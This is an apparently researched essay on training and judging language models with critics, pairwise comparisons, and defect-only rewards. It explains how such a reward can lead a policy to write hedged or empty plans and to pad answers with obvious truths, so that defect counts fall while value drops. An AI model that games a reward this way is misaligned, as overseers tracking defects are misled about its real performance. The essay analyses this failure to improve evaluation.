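To measure this, they had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them in two ways. First, they asked the model whether each answer had any flaws and chose the answer for which it gave "yes" the lower probability. This tests how well the model can *discriminate* between answers. Second, they had the model write a critique of each answer. A human judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were, and they chose the answer with the less severe critique. If choosing by probability gives better answers than choosing by critique, the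 difference is the *discriminator-critique gap*.

Probabilities picked better answers than critiques did for summaries and for the task with a list of logical conditions. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same size from the smallest models to the largest. Critiques did better than probabilities for addition and a reading test, and Saunders and colleagues suspect that this is because the critiques had an unfair advantage. A human checked whether each critique of a summary was valid, and a program with the correct answers checked the critiques in the artificial tasks, but nothing checked the probabilities.

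The gap for summaries does not prove that the model had detected particular flaws and failed to mention them. It might have recognised a labeller's writing style and learned that this labeller's summaries tended to have more flaws. The gap also concerned only the judging of defects, since the labels recorded whether an answer had any. A model might similarly rate one of two defect-free plans higher without being able to explain why, but the experiment did not test this.

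In a passage they mark as highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues consider what such a failure would mean for training. Suppose a model can produce some good outputs but can't always explain why a worse output is worse. If the training signal comes from critiques, it won't discourage the worse output, so developers may never get the good ones. Similarly, in the trader's case, if the critic finds nothing wrong with the lamp, training won't push the policy to pack the two clocks, even if the policy is able to.

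Critiques can also help a model revise its answers, but a revision sometimes has to start from a poor answer. For this reason, Saunders and colleagues were mildly surprised that, with roughly the same amount of computation, revising an answer with the help of good critiques did about as well as writing several new answers and choosing the best. For the trader, a new answer might well produce the two clocks, while a series of small revisions to the lamp would not.

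### What OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find

CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues built at OpenAI, learned mostly from deliberate errors. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one caught the inserted bug, whether it covered all the clear and severe problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. They also rated each critique's overall helpfulness, and CriticGPT learned from these ratings through RLHF.

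The easiest way for a critic to please the contractors was to find the bug they already knew about, though a critique that suggested a much better program could in principle also have earned a high rating for helpfulness. The format also favored finding flaws, since each comment had to begin with a passage quoted from the answer.

Some of CriticGPT's comments do include an alternative. In the example that McAleese and colleagues print, the code is supposed to open files only from a folder called "safedir", but its check is insecure. CriticGPT points this out and recommends a more robust function. This change fixes one defect and leaves the rest of the program as it was. It is like the reviewer's idea of swapping one item in the trader's bag, except that here the swap helps.

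The training worked well for finding defects. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent around 50 minutes on each review. When CriticGPT reported a problem in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless", contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating dropped substantially in only 6% of cases. So a "flawless" rating from one person is weak evidence that an answer has no defects, and even weaker evidence that no better answer was available.

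McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their code samples were short and that the critic still invented bugs fairly often. They did not test whether ChatGPT would write better code if its human evaluators used CriticGPT during training. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics might instead introduce consistent biases of their own.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, says that the work focused on errors "that can be pointed out in one place" but that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. Better critics could find those mistakes by reading the whole answer and connecting its parts. Reading the whole answer would still not reveal that it is worse than an available alternative, because the alternative does not appear in it.

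### What newer critics report

OpenAI later trained a reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, that can search an entire code base and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they wanted it to make fewer comments that were more often right, even if it missed some bugs. Programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. The reviewer should therefore report the findings with the highest value of

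P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer has found a possible bug and is 80% likely to be right. Fixing the bug now would save 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. On average, the comment saves 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 34 minutes. Now suppose the code has no bugs, but a different design might save 300 minutes of later work. The reviewer is only 30% likely to be right, and the programmer would need 120 minutes to check. If a false alarm again wastes 20 minutes, the comment saves 0.3 × 300 − 120 − 0.7 × 20 = −44 minutes on average, so the reviewer should not make it.

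The formula also applies to comments that don't report defects. If the reviewer were 60% likely to be right about the design, that comment would be worth 52 minutes, more than the one about the bug. But a reviewer that has to avoid false alarms will make few design suggestions, because they tend to be uncertain and slow to check.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and made no comment on the other 64%. They warn that teams could begin to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A team could also mistake it for evidence that the change was worth making, or that there was no better way to make it.

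They also found that the reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs using only a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. They reason that writing a correct change can require a broad search, while proving one wrong usually takes only a few well-chosen checks. This advantage may not extend to shortfalls, because finding a better alternative can require the same broad search as writing the code. Their test could not settle this, since it counted only problems people had already identified.

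OpenAI uses stricter checks when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues say these checks should catch as many potential mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms than would be acceptable in a reviewer for programmers. The stricter checks are more sensitive to defects, but their purpose is still to reduce errors.

The reviewers that companies sell are narrower by design. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, the Codex reviewer flags only issues in the categories P0 and P1, which OpenAI describes as high-priority risks. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, its reviewer looks by default for "bugs that would break production", and not for formatting preferences or missing tests. Customers can write instructions that widen either review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that, inside the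 company, the reviewer found something in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines but only 31% of those with under 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Anthropic's own figures therefore measure how often the reviewer finds problems and how often it is right, but not whether a better change was available.

In some recent research, critics do more than find errors. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small models to advise larger coding agents while they work. The critiques combine error detection with high-level feedback and a warning about the remaining budget, so they can affect which approach an agent takes and how it spends its resources. They raised the share of problems that six agents solved on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, by 5.6% to 16.0%. But that benchmark counts any fix that passes the tests as a success, so the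 result does not show whether the critics led the agents to better passing solutions.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic to advise another model, and rewards the critic based on whether that model then completes the task, not for finding errors. This raised a small model's success rate by 25 percentage points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts to answer. On tasks that a model can solve in one pass, however, the critic can learn to write out a complete solution for the other model to copy. The critic then supplies the alternative, as the trader needed, but is no longer an independent check on someone else's work. A reward for success or failure also still gives two successful answers the same score.

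*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) comes closer to judging value. It trains critic models to assess proposals for machine-learning experiments, partly on about 15,500 examples labelled by running the code. The best critic, a fairly small model, reached 66.7% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable general model with no special training for the task. That accuracy is modest, but the critic can learn from how proposals turned out as well as from the flaws visible in them. The method requires running thousands of proposals cheaply, and a charity that can afford only one research programme a year cannot do that.

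## What does a comparison register that a list of defects does not?

The charity could have avoided its mistake by giving the reviewer both proposals and asking which programme to fund. She would not have needed to find an error in Programme A or say what either programme was worth. This would have been a *pairwise comparison*, in which an evaluator decides which of two outputs for the same task is better. She instead did a *pointwise evaluation*, judging one output by itself against a standard or a list of criteria.

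### Two cases that a defect list gets wrong

Suppose a town wants shorter waits at its clinic and receives two plans that cost the same. One would open the clinic on Saturdays, and the other would let nurses treat minor complaints. A hundred reviewers check both plans and find no defects in either, so the plans tie. When the town asks the same reviewers which plan they would choose, 80 choose the one that relies on nurses. The town could not have learned of this preference from the defect lists, which were empty for both plans.

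A defect list can also put two plans in the wrong order. Suppose the Saturday plan is worth 5 on the town's scale. A third plan, to move the clinic to a larger building, contains two minor defects: an addition error in the budget and a public holiday missing from the timetable. It would be worth 12 without them, and each costs 1, so it is worth 10, twice as much as the flawless plan. A reviewer who counts defects still prefers the Saturday plan, and so does one who weights them by severity, because the penalties are then 2 and 0. Splitting the difference in value as before, into what the plans would be worth when repaired and what their defects cost, gives

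V(move) − V(Saturday) = [12 − 5] + [0 − 2] = 5

The two defects would have to cost more than 7 in total before the flawless plan became the better choice.

A reviewer who compares the plans directly judges both brackets at once, but her verdict doesn't separate them, so whoever wrote the better plan never learns about the addition error. It would help the town to ask for a list of defects too, and use it to repair the plan after choosing it.

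### How much better is a plan that wins 80% of the time?

Statisticians often answer this with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a value v and assumes that the probability of an evaluator preferring a to b is

P(a beats b) = e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b))

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite verdict gives the odds, which are e^(v(a) − v(b)). Taking logarithms then gives the difference in value:

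v(a) − v(b) = ln [P / (1 − P)]

For the nurses' plan, P is 0.8, so the difference is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Two plans of equal value would each win half the time, so the difference would be ln 1 = 0. An evaluator who had only the two empty defect lists would also record a difference of 0.

Developers often train reward models with this formula, adjusting the model's scores until the formula's probabilities fit human evaluators' choices. If the evaluators chose the nurses' plan 80% of the time, a well-fitted reward model scores it about 1.39 higher than the Saturday plan, and training the policy on these scores favors plans like it.

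The unit of the 1.39 depends on how much the evaluators disagree, so it can't be read as dollars or hours of waiting. A plan that wins 90% of the time is ahead by 2.20, and one that wins 99% of the time is ahead by 4.60. If all 100 reviewers had chosen the nurses, the formula would give an infinite difference, even if that plan were only slightly better in a way that everyone could see. Nearly everybody prefers either $11 or $1,000 to $10, so the win rates for a gain of $1 and a gain of $990 are almost the same.

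The town can also test the model. Suppose the Saturday plan beats a fourth plan 80% of the time. The nurses' plan should then be 2.77 ahead of the fourth plan and beat it in 16 out of 17 comparisons, or 94%. If it wins much less often, a single scale of value does not describe the reviewers' judgements.

### One dictionary or two

People sometimes reverse their preferences when they see two options together. Hsee (1996) asked people to value two second-hand music dictionaries published in 1993. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, which the questionnaire listed under the heading "Any defects?". One group saw both dictionaries, and two other groups each saw only one.

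People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 if it was intact and $20 if its cover was torn. People who saw both offered more for the torn one, which had more entries. Everyone could see the number of entries, but few people know whether 10,000 is a lot for a music dictionary, while anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

In a 1999 review of such reversals, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues call the two conditions *separate evaluation* and *joint evaluation*. They explain the reversals with the *evaluability hypothesis*, which holds that some attributes are harder than others to judge in isolation, so people who see only one option rely more on the easy ones. Defects tend to be easy to judge in isolation, which gives a second reason why pointwise evaluation favours flawless outputs. Even an evaluator whose instructions allow her to reward value may give it too little weight, because she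 doesn't know what high value would look like.

Someone could defend the first set of dictionary prices by saying that a clean cover matters to them. Hsee (1998) ruled out this defence with dinnerware. People judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. Anyone who received the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have more intact pieces than the smaller set contained. The preference appeared only when people saw one set at a time, and it reversed when they saw both.

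Joint evaluation is not always the better guide. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) repeats examples that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein collected. One compares a candidate for Congress who would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction with another who would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to rate the candidate with the clean record higher when they evaluate the two separately, and the candidate who would create more jobs higher when they evaluate them together. No argument like the one about throwing away broken plates shows which ranking is right. A voter could reasonably care more about the conviction, and the fivefold difference in jobs may distract her from it.

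These experiments show that reversals can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary reviewing. The dictionaries were hypothetical, and Hsee chose the options so that one was better on an attribute that is easy to judge and the other was better on a more important attribute. The hypothesis also implies that expertise should reduce the effect, since a music librarian would know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. Expertise may help less with research plans, because even experts have little practice estimating a plan's expected value. Ranking plans before anyone has carried them out is also difficult.

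### Reminding people of what else the money could do

A shop usually shows the buyer one product and its price, and leaves her to think of other uses for the money. *Opportunity cost neglect*, a 2009 article by Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues, reports that consumers often fail to do this. When the experimenters cued buyers to consider other uses for their money, fewer bought the product and more chose the cheaper of the options on offer. This happened even under conditions meant to make people think hard, and the strength of the effect depended on their general attitude to spending.

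This differs from Hsee's experiments because a cue doesn't have to supply a specific alternative. The buyer already knows she could spend the money on something else, yet reminding her changes what she does. The charity's reviewer was in the same position, since she surely knew the charity could fund other research.

The effect also appears when people spend public money. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, ran experiments with 957 people, some from the Swedish public and some from an international group of experts on setting priorities in health care. Participants played policy makers deciding whether to invest in a public health programme. Drawing their attention to the opportunity cost made them six to ten percentage points less likely to invest, so the reminder changed the decision of perhaps one person in ten or fewer.

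*Evidence for Opportunity Cost Neglect in the Poor*, by Plantinga, Krijnen and colleagues, found no support for the idea that people with little money think of alternatives without prompting. It reports five experiments with 2,325 participants and products priced from $8.50 to $249.99. A tight research budget may similarly fail to make reviewers consider alternatives.

In *Opportunity cost neglect*, a preregistered meta-analysis of earlier studies, Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2025) note that some experiments did not find the effect and that at least one found the opposite, with older people more likely to spend after a reminder. They describe their analysis as the first systematic assessment of how strong the effect is and when it occurs, which suggests that its size was still unsettled after more than a decade of research.

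A reminder can also change a decision without improving it. If it stops someone from buying a film, she may spend the money on something better, or she may save it and regret missing the film. Similarly, a general reminder can make an evaluator more reluctant to approve anything, including the best plan available. Showing her the rival plan avoids this problem because she then has to choose one of the two.

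### The comparison experiment that OpenAI dropped

Saunders and colleagues tried to measure whether critiques helped people compare answers before they measured how many flaws people found with a model's help. They report in an appendix that critiques made the comparisons faster, which they never did for the task of writing critiques. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether critiques made comparisons more accurate, and for that they needed to know which answer was better.

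The researchers had no answer key, so they treated the combined judgement of five people who saw no critiques as the truth. By this standard, critiques written by humans made a single labeller significantly more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The experiment needed much more effort and labelling to show a visible effect than the researchers had expected, so they stopped it and switched to counting flaws.

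A small calculation suggests why it took so much labelling. Suppose each person picks the better answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five people is then right about 84% of the time, so the answer treated as the truth is wrong in about one case out of six. If critiques raise a labeller's real accuracy from 70% to 75%, her agreement with the panel rises by only about 3.4 points. Detecting such a small effect takes many comparisons, and each comparison needs five extra people.

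The panel members also work without help, so if a critique reveals a flaw that all five missed, the labeller who acts on it counts as wrong. Counting flaws in a single summary avoids both problems, because flaws are easier to verify. So the switch doesn't mean comparisons are less informative, but it may lead researchers to study flaws more than their importance justifies.

### Language models as judges

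Developers now often use a language model instead of a human evaluator, which makes it easy to run both pointwise and pairwise judging on the same answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from versions of Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. The study used reference scores that came with the data as a proxy for the answers' true quality.

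Landesberg measured how much of the possible gain the judge captured by picking the answer with the highest score:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

Each term is the average quality of the answers chosen that way. In one of the paper's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge who gives all four the same score has to pick at random, which yields an average of 0.74 instead of the available 0.90, and a recovery of 0%.

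GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer for 31.6% of questions, compared with about 25% for guessing. Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to two-thirds of the pairs. For 99% of questions, at least two answers shared the top score. Saunders and colleagues' labellers had to give a 7 to every summary without a flaw, but GPT-5 bunched its scores without being required to.

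Landesberg ran both methods on the same 7,000 pairs to see whether GPT-5 could tell the tied answers apart. When GPT-5 saw the two answers together and could choose either one or a tie, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 now picked a winner in almost all, with 78.5% accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for small differences in quality to 94.1% for large ones. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its separate scores did not show.

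The size of the improvement is less certain. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which raises the recovery figures above what they would be for similar answers alone. The reference scores are also only a proxy for quality. GPT-5 may have been unusually prone to ties, since the later GPT-5.2 reached a recovery of 69.4% with separate scores in a sample of about 500 questions.

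When GPT-5 scored two answers separately and gave them different scores, it agreed with the reference about which was better in 98.2% of pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, but in only 67.6% of pairs of similar answers. Adding the unhelpful answers to the test raised the overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference from 0.47 to 0.82. Someone who saw only the 0.82 correlation might overestimate how well GPT-5 chooses between two good answers. Tests that mix defective outputs with sound ones can similarly overstate a judge's ability to find shortfalls.

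### Why a longer list of criteria may not help

A pointwise evaluator could try to avoid ties with a better list of criteria, one that also covers qualities such as originality and usefulness, but someone has to write the list before knowing how the outputs will differ. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that first write a list of criteria from the question alone, then use it to pick the best of several answers. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the lists lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 57.04% to 50.63%. They made almost no difference for the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

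Yue and colleagues had a model sort Qwen3-8B's failures by cause, and the most common cause, at 34.2%, was a missing criterion. A list of criteria written from the question alone can leave out what separates the answers. The charity's reviewer, for example, probably wouldn't have listed "replaces the standard test" before she knew of Programme B. Yue and colleagues add that a plain list of criteria, each applied separately, is a poor format for a head-to-head comparison.

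*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of its checklist. The judge, also based on Qwen3-8B, chose between two answers, the worse of which had the more attractive style. It was right 61.0% of the time with no checklist, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3%, about chance, with a poor one. But GPT-5 had graded the checklists partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one. The 74.7% therefore depends on a checklist selected with knowledge of the right answer, which an evaluator would not yet have.

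Some researchers train judges on comparisons, then use them to evaluate outputs one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) argues that pairwise examples carry a training signal that pointwise examples lack. Its method turns the pointwise examples into pairs and trains a small judge on both. Because the trained judge needs only one response at a time, it suits systems that must accept or reject each step before taking the next. Training on pairs may make the judge better at recognizing good responses.

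### When comparison makes judging worse

An evaluator who must pick a winner will pick one, even for a bad reason. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open models as judges, two Llama and two Qwen. They recorded which of two answers to everyday questions each judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering tone without changing its facts, and asked the judges again. About 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with about 9% of verdicts based on separate scores.

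In a second test, all the answers followed their formatting instructions and the judges were told to consider nothing else, so a tie was the correct verdict. Judges gave tied scores in 85–93% of cases when they scored the answers separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when they compared them in pairs. Together with Landesberg's results, this suggests that pointwise judges tend to report ties and pairwise judges tend to report winners, whether or not the answers differ. Which error is worse depends on how many pairs really are equal.

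The low flip rate could mean that separate scores are accurate, or only that they rarely change. Tripathi and colleagues have some evidence for accuracy. They paired an answer that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all three, and made the worse answer more assertive. The larger models' pairwise accuracy fell sharply when the worse answer broke one or two instructions, while their separate scores stayed about as accurate. But a broken formatting instruction is a defect, and separate scoring is good at finding defects. None of their tests used two defect-free answers of clearly different value.

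Such distractions matter most when someone can profit from them. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose considerably in the pairwise rankings without giving better information. Rankings based on scoring each answer separately changed less. All four judges were fairly small or old by today's standards, so current models may be harder to distract, but people still have an incentive to find something that distracts them.

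Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is shorter. These preferences are *intransitive*, and no set of values fits them, because A would need a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A. Tripathi and colleagues looked for cases in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, and found them in 10.8% of samples for a small Llama 3 model and 7.6% for a larger one. When preferences form a full cycle, as in the example above, every output loses to another, so there is no best output to measure a shortfall against.

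A third option can also change the ranking of the first two. In another test, the same models ranked three answers at a time, and replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of samples, depending on the model and on where the replacement appeared.

The number of pairs to compare also grows much faster than the number of outputs. With n outputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 4,950 for a hundred. *SCAN* (2025) accepts that pairwise judging is usually more reliable but rejects it because it takes so many comparisons. Landesberg found that GPT-5 and a smaller model both did worse when they compared all the pairs among four answers than when they scored each answer separately, once the test accounted for the amount of text each method used. A knockout tournament among a hundred outputs needs only 99 comparisons, but if the judge's preferences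 are intransitive, the winner may depend on how the outputs are paired.

### Comparisons only cover the candidate set

The *candidate set* is the group of outputs the evaluator is given. Even an evaluator who compares perfectly can only find the best output in that set. Suppose a policy writes research plans for the charity, the plans' values are spread evenly between 3 and 5, and the set doesn't include Programme B, which is worth 12. The best of n plans is then worth 3 + 2n/(n + 1) on average.

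| Plans in the candidate set | Pairs to compare | Average value of the best plan | Shortfall against Programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 7.67 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.60 | 7.40 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.98 | 7.02 |

The shortfall never drops below 7, however many plans the policy writes. The evaluator could not tell this from her own verdicts. If every plan were worth 7 more, so that the values ran from 10 to 12, the differences between the plans would be the same, and the Bradley–Terry formula would therefore give the same win rates. Landesberg's measure has the same limit, because its "best answer" is the best of those in the set. An evaluator who always picked the best of the policy's plans would have a recovery of 100% and still leave the charity at least 7 short.

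In practice, she may not even find the best plan in the set, because outputs from one policy tend to be similar. Landesberg ran a small trial with several answers from a single model to each of 24 questions. Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated fairly well with the reference, at 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The scores were almost useless for choosing among answers to the same question, so most of the agreement must have been about which questions had good answers. The recovery figure is very uncertain with only 24 questions, but this setup is the closest to ordinary training, where a policy's outputs often compete only with each other.

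Pointwise evaluation can show that every answer in a set is poor, which comparison can't. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests models on grading students' mathematics, notes that scoring one answer at a time is particularly important where people need calibrated, absolute judgements. A teacher with a fixed marking scheme can see that a whole class did badly, but a ranking would put somebody at the top however poor the work was. If the charity knew that good programmes in its field are usually worth about 10, a reviewer could score the policy's best plan at 5 and conclude that something better probably exists, though she still wouldn't know what it was.

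If someone adds Programme B to the candidate set, a single comparison is enough to show that it is better. B is worth 12 and the other plan 5, so the evaluator doesn't need to be very accurate or put a number on either. A plan picked at random from the policy's output is worth 4 on average. Choosing the best of a hundred such plans raises this by 0.98, while adding Programme B raises it by 8, whether the idea comes from an expert, another policy or the reviewer herself.

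## What does a reward that only penalises defects teach?

A reviewer who misses a shortfall costs the charity one year's money, but a policy trained on her judgements repeats the omission in everything it writes. A *defect-only reward* is a training signal that subtracts points for defects found and adds nothing for value achieved. A short calculation shows what kind of policy it favours.

### The best policy under this reward

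Let D(y) be the number of defects that evaluators and critics find in an output y (a count here, not a cost as before), and let λ be the penalty for each one. The reward is

R(y) = −λD(y)

Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving far from the *starting policy* π0, the model as it was before this stage of training, because it already writes fluent, sensible text. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

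KL(π‖π0) = sum over all y of π(y) × ln[π(y)/π0(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the new policy writes y. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. If β is the strength of this penalty, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π0)

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total. A little more probability on y changes the total at a rate of R(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π0(y)] + 1), so this quantity must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

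π*(y) ∝ π0(y) × e^(−λD(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result for any reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) adds that every other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*, so only π* reaches it.

If λ/β is 5, each defect cuts an output's probability relative to a defect-free output by more than 99%. As the penalty gets heavier, the best policy approaches the starting policy with all the defective outputs removed. The defect-free outputs keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

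The formula does not include an output's value. Suppose the starting policy proposes Programme A nine times as often as Programme B. Both proposals are defect-free, so the best policy under a defect-only reward also proposes A nine times as often, even though B is worth 12 and A only 3. If the reward also added 0.5β for each unit of value, B's nine extra units would multiply its odds by e^4.5, or about 90. The policy would then propose B about ten times as often as A.

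### Ambitious, routine and hedged plans

The blood-test programmes have no defects, but in practice some kinds of plan contain more defects than others, so a reward that only penalises defects changes how often the policy writes each kind. Suppose a starting policy writes three types of research plan. Each plan has at most one defect, which halves its value.

| Type of plan | Share of outputs | Value if defect-free | Chance of being defect-free | Average value |
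|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 20% | 10 | 0.30 | 6.50 |
| Routine | 50% | 4 | 0.70 | 3.40 |
| Hedged | 30% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 |

Before training, 30.5% of the plans have a defect and the average value is 3.29. How training changes these figures depends on how well the policy can predict defects.

Suppose first that it can tell which of its own plans are defective. Under a heavy penalty it writes only the defect-free ones, which were 6% (ambitious), 35% (routine) and 28.5% (hedged) of its original output. Dividing by their total of 69.5% gives the new shares, and the average value is

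(0.06 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.285 × 1) / 0.695 = 3.29

The policy's plans no longer have any defects, but their average value is the same as before to two decimal places. If the mix of plan types had stayed the same, removing the defects would have raised the average to 4.30. But the mix changes enough to cancel that gain. The share of ambitious plans falls from 20% to about 9%, because most of them were defective, and the share of hedged plans rises to 41%.

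If the policy can't detect which plans are defective and can only choose which type to write, it can reduce defects only by writing fewer plans of the types that tend to have them.

| | Before training | Can tell which plans are defective, heavy penalty | Can only choose the type, λ/β = 5 | Can only choose the type, very heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 20% | 8.6% | 1.7% | 0% |
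| Routine | 50% | 50.4% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Hedged | 30% | 41.0% | 66.5% | 100% |
| Plans with a defect | 30.5% | 0% | 14% | 5% |
| Average value | 3.29 | 3.29 | 1.84 | 0.98 |

In the last column, the plans have lost 70% of their value, but the defect rate has fallen from 30.5% to 5%, so a developer who tracks only defects concludes that training is going well.

Better plans were available in both cases. A policy that can recognise defects could write only defect-free ambitious plans, worth 10 each, since 6% of its original output was like this. Its average shortfall is therefore 6.7. A policy that can choose only the type of plan could write all ambitious plans, including those with defects, and average 6.5, so its average shortfall is about 5.5.

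These results depend on the invented numbers. If defective plans were worth nothing, the starting average would be 2.29, and a policy that could recognise them would gain a full point by dropping them. A real policy might also learn to repair its ambitious plans, which is presumably what developers want when they penalise defects. But the reward is the same whether the policy repairs an ambitious plan or writes a hedged one, so the policy will probably learn whichever is easier.

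### Saying less

Vague plans have fewer defects partly because they make fewer checkable claims. "The new test will cost under $5 and miss fewer than 2% of cases" can be wrong in two ways, while "The new test may turn out to be cheaper" can hardly be wrong. If each checkable claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a plan with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and a plan with five claims has a 77% chance.

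Penalising the proportion of wrong claims instead of their number rewards padding. A plan with one error in 20 claims has an error rate of 5%, and adding 80 obvious truths lowers it to 1%. If critics treated vagueness as a defect, the emptiest plans would fail, but a specific plan for Programme A would still pass.

An empty answer has no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a mistake, unless that answer is counted as one. The KL penalty offers some protection, because the starting policy rarely gives empty answers. But suppose a task is so hard that every real attempt contains one defect, and the starting policy leaves the answer blank once in a thousand times. The best policy then leaves it blank 13% of the time when λ/β is 5, and 96% of the time when λ/β is 10.

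### When to answer and when to abstain

Sometimes abstaining is right, and Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for such cases. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and a model that is 80% confident would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering, so it should abstain. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

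Without the point for a correct answer, the expected score from answering is −(1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is below zero for every p under 1. A model that is 99.9% sure of its answer still has a higher expected score if it abstains, and a model that is completely certain has the same expected score either way.

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | Always answer |
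| Confidence threshold t | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 | Answer if p > t |
| Defect-only | 0 | −1 | 0 | Abstain unless certain |

The reward's effect depends on a correct answer scoring more than abstaining. Adding a point to all three outcomes would not change what the model learns, because the differences between their scores would stay the same.

Kalai and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, in which models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so a guess can only help, and they argue that this encourages the mistake. They want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold for answering in the question, so that one model can do well at every threshold. Training with 1 point for a right answer and a fixed penalty λ for a wrong one builds in a single threshold, λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right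 for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two such systems. TruthRL uses λ = 1, so its threshold is 50%, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty.

Models can follow a stated confidence threshold at least roughly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the open model Gemma 27B abstained more often when its instructions set a higher threshold. Without a stated threshold, it usually answered unless its confidence was below about 39%.

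The extra point stops the policy from giving empty answers, but not from hedging. Suppose a defect-free plan scores 1, a defective plan scores −1 and no plan scores 0. If the policy can choose only the type of plan, its expected reward is −0.4 for an ambitious plan, 0.4 for a routine one and 0.9 for a hedged one, so it still writes only hedged plans. To change that, the reward for a defect-free plan has to depend on the plan's value.

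### When every sample gets the same score

The formula for π* describes where training would end if it could find the best policy. In practice, training takes many small steps, each of which requires a difference in reward.

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the policy write several outputs for the same task and rewards each one relative to the others. The adjusted reward, called the *advantage*, is

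A = (output's reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

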